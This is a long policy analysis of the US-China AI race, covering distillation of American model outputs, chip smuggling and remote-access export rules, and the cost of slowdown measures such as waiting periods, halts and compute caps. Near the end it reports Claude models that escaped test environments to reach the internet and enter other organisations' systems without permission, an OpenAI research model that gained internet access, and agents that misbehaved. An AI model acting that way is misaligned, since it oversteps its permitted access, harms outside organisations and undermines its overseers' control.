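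In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a Global Times article about Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that nearly all developers distil one another's models. It says Chinese companies are easier to catch because American models run on their developers' servers, while anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and distil it unobserved.

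Those replies dispute whether the practice is wrong or unusual more than whether it happened. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs is fairly strong, but counting exchanges doesn't show how much the outputs improved their models.

### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

Chhabra estimated that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation, a difference of six to nine months. Chinese developers roughly kept pace with American ones in the 18 months between DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and Chhabra's estimate, so they made about 18 months' worth of progress. If distillation began to matter around the time of R1's release and accounts for the six-to-nine-month difference, it supplied between a third and a half of that progress.

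Chhabra published no calculation, and Anthropic wants both tighter controls and protection from distillation. The true share is probably lower.

Most of China's catching up came before the copying campaigns that Anthropic has described. On the chart of Epoch AI's capability index that SCSP uses, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. But earlier copying, especially from OpenAI's models, may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP says that benchmark scores cannot separate home-grown gains from distilled ones.

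The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to which company has the best model. In the February figures, MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, but Moonshot went on to release the strongest Chinese models. DeepSeek has often led the Chinese field but had only 150,000 exchanges, though it may have taken much more from OpenAI.

Even the largest campaign produced little text by the standards of AI training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1% of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. At 10,000 tokens each, it would still be under 5%. That is too little to give these models their general knowledge, so distilled text must have its effect mainly in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data and care more about its quality.

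*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation's role is limited there too. Developers mostly use distilled data as a "cold start", to get a model good enough for reinforcement learning to work. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which the developer has to run on its own chips. The essay adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the starting data, but that Chinese companies distil, as Zyphra does, because it is much cheaper than managing people.

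*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives distillation a larger role. It credits Chinese developers with strong researchers and good base models, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to a nearly frontier one. A developer can learn from a stronger model what it would otherwise have to discover by experiment. That matters most to companies that can't afford many experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

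These two accounts are compatible, since starting with distillation can save a lot of time even if most of the final ability comes from later training. But the essay's point about experts suggests that if distillation supplies a third of Chinese progress today, losing it could slow Chinese developers by less than a third, because they would pay experts to replace some of the data.

So Chhabra's estimate of a third to a half looks more like an upper limit on the share of Chinese progress that comes from distillation. A halted US would have a full year before China caught up only if copying of every kind supplied about 80% of Chinese progress. Routes other than distillation would have to be very large to reach that share, which is another reason to prefer an estimate of seven to nine months.

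Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, because a developer needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This is only partly convincing. Training on 300 billion tokens would take about 1% of the compute DeepSeek used for V4-Pro's main training run, so a chip shortage does little to prevent distillation, though it does restrict the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

### Would a US slowdown slow China?

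Lifland and colleagues think Chinese progress would slow if US progress did, because Chinese companies would have less to distil and steal. mtslive's *America First* goes further. It asserts that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the US could control the pace of AI development without anyone else's agreement.

MiniMax's behaviour supports the basic claim. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, evidently expecting to learn more from it than from the old one.

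But a Chinese slowdown would come later than the American one, because Chinese developers would still have about six months' worth of better American models to learn from when the US slowed. Gan's diffusion term, with the two sets of values used earlier for pacing, gives a rough idea of the delay. If the US dropped to half speed, Chinese developers would still be moving at about three-quarters of their old speed after six months and at 60% to 65% after a year. They would take about two years to slow to nearly half speed.

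Some kinds of help would also last longer than others:

| What Chinese developers get from the US | What happens to it if the US halts |
|---|---|
| Outputs for distillation | Useful until Chinese models match the American models they can reach |
| American models as research assistants | Just as useful as before, until Chinese models are as good |
| Published research and former employees | Old knowledge stays useful, but less new knowledge arrives |
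| Smuggled and rented chips | No direct effect |

Of the items in the table, research assistance fits least well with the idea that Chinese progress would slow if US progress did. A Chinese developer that uses Claude to write code and plan experiments speeds up its own research, and that help could let it overtake a US company that has halted. Distillation can also lead to a model better than the US original, if the developer uses the original's tasks and answers to start its own reinforcement learning.

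The claim also depends on what American companies stop doing. If they stopped training but kept releasing stronger models they had already built, Chinese developers would keep getting better models to copy while the American frontier stood still. If the companies stopped releases too, Chinese developers would immediately have no new models to copy, though they could keep learning from the older ones unless the companies withdrew them.

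A company can also withhold its best models without slowing its research, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. 祁 (Qi) believes American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own compute, data and original methods. If the American companies succeed, China's lag will grow before any US slowdown begins, and Chinese progress, though slower, will depend less on the US.

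Lifland and colleagues' proposal would make American companies publish safety research. This would help Chinese developers, who could read it, and some of it would improve capabilities too. The effect is probably small compared with that of the cut in capabilities research, but it is a reason to allow exceptions for results that would mainly help a competitor.

A US slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, but later and less than American ones. The effect would be largest if American companies had already made distillation difficult and stopped releasing better models. It would be smallest if they kept selling access freely while Chinese developers replaced the missing data with work by their own experts.

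Theft of a finished model could remove the lead at once, whether or not distillation continued. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, recalled that in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, China steals an American model and goes from six months behind to about two. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a government's hackers could do far more. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told Congress the same month that US agencies had not kept up with China's attempts to steal technology. A halt would give companies time to improve their security, but until they did, a thief could take the model their lead depended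 on.

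## How many advanced chips does China get anyway?

Chinese companies get about half of their compute by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and the rest from chips that they buy legally or that Chinese companies design. The US government changed its policies on several of these routes in 2026 and could change them again during a slowdown.

### Smuggling

Smugglers usually send chips to China through a third country. A company in, say, Malaysia orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and then sends them on, often through what City Journal calls "a web of shell companies and third-country intermediaries". American companies export millions of controlled chips a year, but City Journal says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had only 12 export control officers around the world.

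The often-quoted figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It was the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's 450,000 and Epoch AI's 660,000 are larger partly because they cover several years. They also count chips by computing power, so one of Nvidia's newest chips counts as more than one H100. Still, if 140,000 is about right for 2024, most of the smuggling has probably happened since then.

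Two prosecutions give an idea of how large individual smuggling operations can be. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They said this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would contain about 60,000 chips at $40,000 per installed chip, though they may not all have reached China. One operation of that size could account for a large part of a year's smuggling, so an estimate that missed one could be far off.

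### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, renting advanced chips was much easier than smuggling them because it was generally legal. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the chips even for a data centre outside China, but a Malaysian company could buy them, keep them in Malaysia and sell computing time to the Chinese company.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals. Companies that rented out chips before November may therefore still face legal trouble.

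ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents is very uncertain, partly because it is hard to tell renting from smuggling. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been under investigation since 2024. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the authorities suspected it of sending restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Rhodium Group says the investigation is about supplying American compute to Chinese customers, which could also mean renting it. A headline linked from The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts Nvidia chip sales to China in the Megaspeed case at more than $7 billion, or about 175,000 chips at the price used above. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

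### Licensed sales

The US reversed its policy on legal chip sales to China twice in 2025. In April, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China. In July, it said it would license them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying H20s, and Nvidia sold few more. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25%.

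Nvidia had sold roughly 1.5 million H20s by April. Together they have only about as much raw computing power as 225,000 H100s, half as much as the smuggled chips. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as an H100.

In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the terms for selling H200-class chips. An independent laboratory must confirm the capabilities of the chips in each shipment before export. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. For each product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

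That generous cap would let Nvidia ship 500,000 H200s to China for every million it ships to American customers, and each 500,000 would increase ChinaTalk's total for China by about 18%. But in February 2026, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved only small quantities, that it had not yet earned any revenue from them, and that it did not know whether Beijing would allow the imports.

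### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C is equivalent to 0.77 of an H100, so Huawei would make the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s if it met its target.

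SMIC's first difficulty is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and SMIC can't buy them because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let the only company that makes them sell them to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

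Such errors lower the yield, the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the 910C's yield had doubled in a year to about 40%. A higher yield would let SMIC produce more working chips with the same machines.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The US restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that would supply 250,000 chips, less than half of Huawei's target. Huawei would have to take the rest of the memory from its foreign stockpile.

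Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced more than 2 million processor dies that Huawei had ordered through another company. *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, by RAND's Heim, calls this "TSMC's Secret Pipeline to China". A 910C combines two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. People count some of these chips as Chinese, which makes SMIC's own capacity look larger than it is.

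A reasonable estimate of China's advanced chip production in 2026 is 200,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents, depending mainly on memory supply. Even the top of that range is less than half of what Chinese companies rent abroad. But the estimate relies on forecasts from 2025, and memory production could grow quickly.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The bureau's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. (US government documents now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

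Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point. One that already served them must get a licence by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

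"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s for a single data centre or for several that work as one. Smaller rentals remain legal but would be of little use for training a frontier model. The main training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro would take about a year on 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Chinese companies would have to spread their rentals over more than 1,300 separate data centres to keep renting 1 million H100-equivalents without licences.

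The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule gives factories like TSMC's fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip, which should make it harder for Huawei to obtain dies through deception again, as it did with the 2 million.

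On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Sending them a product covered by the export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. One of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), but did not say that they had diverted any chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations in the US and Singapore continue.

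Chinese companies can still get around the rule in several ways:

- **Licences.** BIS will judge applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so the rule could end most renting or simply put the US government in charge of it.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. A company could rent chips for this purpose and train a language model on them, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell the difference.
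- **Chips in the United States.** The rule covers exports to overseas data centres, so it appears not to cover renting in the US itself.
- **Subsidiaries.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* would automatically extend restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Washington suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company can set up a new subsidiary and BIS has to find it and list it separately.

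Chips already installed abroad are also hard to control. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's future supply, but that threat works less well on an operator that doesn't want more chips.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several bills in Congress that would close some of these gaps. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under export control law, giving the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, which would help mainly against smuggling.

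### How long would the compute lead last?

In its transactional scenario, where Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud providers, Rhodium projects that the compute ratio will peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China greatly expands its own chip production. In the strict scenario, which ends smuggling, unregulated renting and H200 sales, the ratio is 12 in 2027 instead of 6. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows fast.

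Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy. Assuming the same US total throughout, Chinese companies would have compute equal to about 6% of that total in 2030 under strict enforcement and weak Chinese production. Either fast growth in Chinese production or the more permissive US policy would raise that to 20%, and both together would raise it to 33%.

The table uses the catch-up equation to show what these ratios would mean for a slowdown. It assumes, as before, that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that diffusion continues at 0.099 a month. It also assumes that the capability lag has had time to adjust to each new ratio.

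| Rhodium's projection | Compute ratio | Time for China to catch a halted US | Lowest share of full speed at which the US is never overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, without stricter enforcement | 6 | 9 months | 41% |
| 2027, transactional | 7 | 10 months | 38% |
| 2027, strict | 12 | 13 months | 29% |
| 2030, transactional, weak Chinese production | 5 | 8 months | 45% |
| 2030, transactional, strong Chinese production | 3 | 5.5 months | 58% |
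| 2030, strict, weak Chinese production | 17 | 14 months | 24% |
| 2030, strict, strong Chinese production | 5 | 8 months | 45% |

Strict enforcement would make a possible halt in 2027 about four months longer. For pacing, a US running at half speed would eventually be overtaken if the ratio of US to Chinese compute were below 4. The ratio stays above 4 in every case except the transactional policy with strong Chinese production. But Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, and it says neither can work unless smuggling and unregulated renting are stopped. If both continued while Washington also licensed more sales and rentals, the ratio could fall below 3.

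The transactional policy has one advantage for a slowdown. American cloud providers can cut off a customer in a day, but nobody can take back chips already in China. If China raced ahead while the US slowed down, the US could end the rentals. With weak Chinese chip production, that would push the ratio from 5 towards 17 by 2030. With strong production, threatening to do this would be much less useful, since the ratio would rise only from 3 to about 5. China would also keep any models it had already trained on the rented chips.

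The controls could also fail after a slowdown begins, which Parrack lists among the main objections to the case for pacing. Parrack calls the American compute lead "multiyear", and the US would keep its existing chips if the controls collapsed. But the ratio of American to Chinese compute could fall quickly, because both countries add so many chips every year.

Suppose the US starts with six times China's compute and doubles its own in a year. If the controls failed at the start of that year and Chinese companies added a quarter as much as American ones, in line with their spending in 2025, the US lead would fall to 4.8 times. If Chinese companies could raise enough money to add well over half as much, as in the Institute for Progress's projection for open chip sales, the lead would fall to about 2.7 times. Half speed would still be safe in the first case but not in the second.

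If an American developer's compute advantage fell by half, it could also no longer follow Parrack's suggestion to spend twice as much compute on research as its Chinese rival. That would take 114% of the American developer's compute, up from 57% today.

The US could speed up again if it noticed the failure in time, but the Megaspeed case is discouraging. US authorities began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but BIS did not list it until November 2026. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed the listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted to go ahead. The government therefore took about two years to act against one company, while China could probably catch up with a halted US in seven to 12 months.

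A short halt is less exposed to this problem than years of pacing, because companies need time to order chips, install them and train models on them. Pacing would work only while the controls did. In 2025, the US government went from banning the H20 to approving the H200 in eight months, so a plan to pace for several years should not depend on today's rules lasting. It would be safer to tie the permitted speed to regular estimates of Chinese compute and let American companies speed up if the ratio approached 4. If the estimates remained as uncertain as they are now, companies would have to start speeding up well before that.

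## What would each form of restraint cost, and would US companies accept it?

Under the measures being discussed in the United States, companies would lose anywhere from a few days to a year or more of frontier progress. The amount depends on whether one counts *calendar delay*, which is how much later a model arrives than it would have at full speed, or *lost lead*, which is how much closer Chinese developers get because of the delay.

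A measure can delay a model's release without slowing the frontier. Under a voluntary framework that the White House reviewed with four companies in August 2026, developers can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). Customers might get the model a month late, but its developer could already be using it to build the next one, so the frontier need not slow.

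### From testing rules to a full pause

Testing and reporting rules would use up the least of the US lead. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that they would cost 1% to 2% of training costs, which works out to three to six days of lead. Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that this counts only the direct cost. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Compliance work may also deter talented recruits, and rules tend to accumulate, as they did in banking after 2008.

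Krishnan is probably right that the true cost is higher, but he gives no figure. If it were ten times Alexander's 2%, the rules would shorten the lead by one to two months, using Alexander's own conversion of cost into time. That delay would matter, but it would not keep growing, because a fixed percentage cost leaves American compute growing at the same rate as before.

Under its new waiting period, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work during that time. Capabilities research continues with the previous best model, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given.

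That loss can be roughly estimated. Cunningham and colleagues found that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research about 9% more productive. The best score rose from about 145 in April 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or between four and five points every three months. A company that trains a better model every three months would therefore make its research about 1.5 times as fast with each model, so any waiting period would set it back by a third of the length of the wait. A 14-day wait would set it back about five days per model, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for federal law would set it back 20 to 30 days. These figures are probably too high for now, because a shortage of chips also limits research, but they will rise if AI takes over more of the work.

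OpenAI gave up somewhat more in its autumn halt, which lasted about 11 days, than Anthropic did in its wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it will start in January instead of November, and later still if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. No incident caused the delay. The next generation should arrive at least six weeks late, but Anthropic can keep improving its methods and existing models in the meantime, so it loses less than six weeks of progress. It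 is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work. Nobody has quantified how much that slows it down.

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. By the arithmetic above, researchers would use models three generations old and work at about 30% of full speed. If the US had only a sixfold compute lead, China would eventually overtake an American industry that slow. The estimate extrapolates far from the 9% figure, but it suggests that lawmakers should treat a nine-month wait as much stricter than a 90-day one.

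The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose on compute for capability research would roughly halve research speed and delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each one, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Classifying the jobs would be difficult. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that there are many edge cases.

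The cap would cost companies less money than its effect on progress suggests. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, giving the company almost three times as much compute to sell. A late release costs a lot of money but perhaps takes no time away from research. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period.

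A full pause is the most expensive option and the easiest to enforce. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers as a stopgap until milder rules are ready. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause also uses time badly, because it may not give researchers the most time with the models that matter most. felipecalerof prefers limits on research compute that tighten or loosen as capabilities change.

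### A budget for leads of three, six and twelve months

The table shows what each measure would do if every American company adopted it for a year. It uses the catch-up equation with Chinese research at 41% of full American speed, which fits a sixfold compute lead, and assumes that each starting lead would have held steady if American companies had continued at full speed. All figures are in months of full-speed American progress.

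| Measure | Progress lost in the year | Lead left, starting from 3 | Starting from 6 | Starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting rules, at 2% of training costs | 0.1 to 0.2 | at least 2.8 | at least 5.8 | at least 11.8 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| One complete halt of six weeks | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Six-week halt after every six months of work | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
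| 60-day wait for every new model | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 90-day wait for every new model | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 15% cap on capability research | 6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Full pause | 12 | level after 4.5 months | level after 9 months | 2.9 |

Even a three-month lead would give American companies enough time for testing rules, a 14-day wait and an occasional six-week halt. A 90-day wait would use up half the lead. The cap would leave about three weeks of the lead, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of how far behind China is.

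The best single estimate of today's US lead is six months, which is more than enough for every form of restraint short of the cap. The cap would leave a lead of two and a half months, which is enough only if chip controls hold and nobody steals a model. With a 12-month lead, the US could halt for a year and still be about three months ahead. But 12 months is the bottom of the range that Anthropic hopes stricter controls would produce, and no current measurement is close to that.

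The one-off halt shows most clearly how delaying US models differs from shrinking the US lead. Six weeks without progress would cut a six-month lead by 1.3 months at first. By the end of the year, American companies would be back at full speed and would have regained almost two-thirds of the lost lead, but their models would still arrive six weeks late.

If halts recur with every generation, a six-month lead settles at about four months in the model, because Chinese developers have less to copy as they get closer. Simply subtracting 2.2 months every year would wrongly suggest that the lead runs out in under three years. The 14-day wait and the six-monthly halts together would shorten the lead more than either would alone, reducing a six-month lead to about 4.3 months in the first year and a three-month lead to 1.9.

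### Would accidents cost as much time anyway?

Parrack argues that pacing may slow the US little, if at all, because racing also causes delays. Parrack's main example is OpenAI, where failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have caused delays of weeks to months.

The public record supports the lower end of that range. Besides the 11 days in September, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did poorly in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In total, OpenAI halted or reduced training for a little under a month, and customers waited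 about a month longer for a new model.

A month is longer than the total delay from a year of 14-day waits, and not far short of Anthropic's six weeks. If mild restraint prevented accidents like these, it could well save as much time as it takes. That isn't true of the cap, which would set a company back six months in a year, far more than any company has lost to accidents.

It is also unclear whether going slower would have prevented the accidents. After the September incident, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training, which a company can do at any speed. Anthropic talks more about caution than its rivals do, but it has also had such incidents. It reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

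The better argument for Parrack's view is that a future accident could lead the government to impose a long halt in a hurry. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, and future incidents could be worse. Alexander makes a similar point about regulation, comparing a panic over AI with the effect of the September 11 attacks on aviation. Nobody has estimated how likely such a halt is, so the budget can't include a figure for it.

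### Each company's nearest rival is American

The budget assumes that all American companies slow down together, which none has yet agreed to do. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, he also said that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that slows down alone is therefore likely to be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one catches up.

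A company that paused alone would therefore hurt itself more than it hurt the country. If Anthropic stopped for six weeks and its rivals kept going, the American frontier would barely slow, and the US would keep its lead over China. The pause would also add little time for safety work, except on Anthropic's own models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that a unilateral pause would mostly "change who the front-runner is". In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop large training runs for six months, but no company did.

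Many people inside the companies would like to be able to slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft all agreed within hours, Parekh reports, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not.

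Anthropic's waiting period is better evidence of what a company will accept, because it slows the company's progress. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and linked the difference to pressure from investors. By the estimates above, Anthropic loses less than three weeks of progress a year by waiting 14 days, but would lose almost four months by waiting 90, which could be its entire lead over its American rivals. If a law imposed the same wait on all of them, their order would stay roughly the same.

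Amodei believes one company's example can still change the others. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This "race to the top" may work for practices that help a company hire, such as publishing safety research. It seems less likely to work for a long delay, since a rival can gain more by not delaying.

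### Why can't the companies just agree to slow down?

An agreement would solve the companies' problem, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts tend to condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that an agreed pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

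A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1970s the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that they had banned competitive bidding because it would endanger the public. Felstead doubts that today's courts would accept the argument that competition in AI is too dangerous. If each company decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing stops the others from continuing. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but each is also evidence of an agreement. Even a company that expected to win in court would have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

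The risk is already real. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. By then the companies had asked for an exemption from competition law, and the administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both new safety rules and protection from competition law. In October, the administration's view was summarized in another Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

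Some critics on the left agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. But many of the experts wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of shared tests or security standards, which, unlike a slowdown, don't require anyone to hold back a product.

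### The White House accord and the case for a law

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, Mascellino writes, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

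None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the budget above, the accord belongs with testing and reporting rules, which use little of the lead. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text mentions that laws might follow, but it creates no legal duties, so a company that slowed down because of the accord could not tell a court that it was obeying the law.

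Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Karpf thinks self-policing will fail, and his argument applies to Amodei's plans as much as to the accord. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies as supervisors do inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. Without that requirement, he expects the evaluators either to depend on the industry's money or to earn so much less than the companies' staff that they soon apply to work for the companies. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

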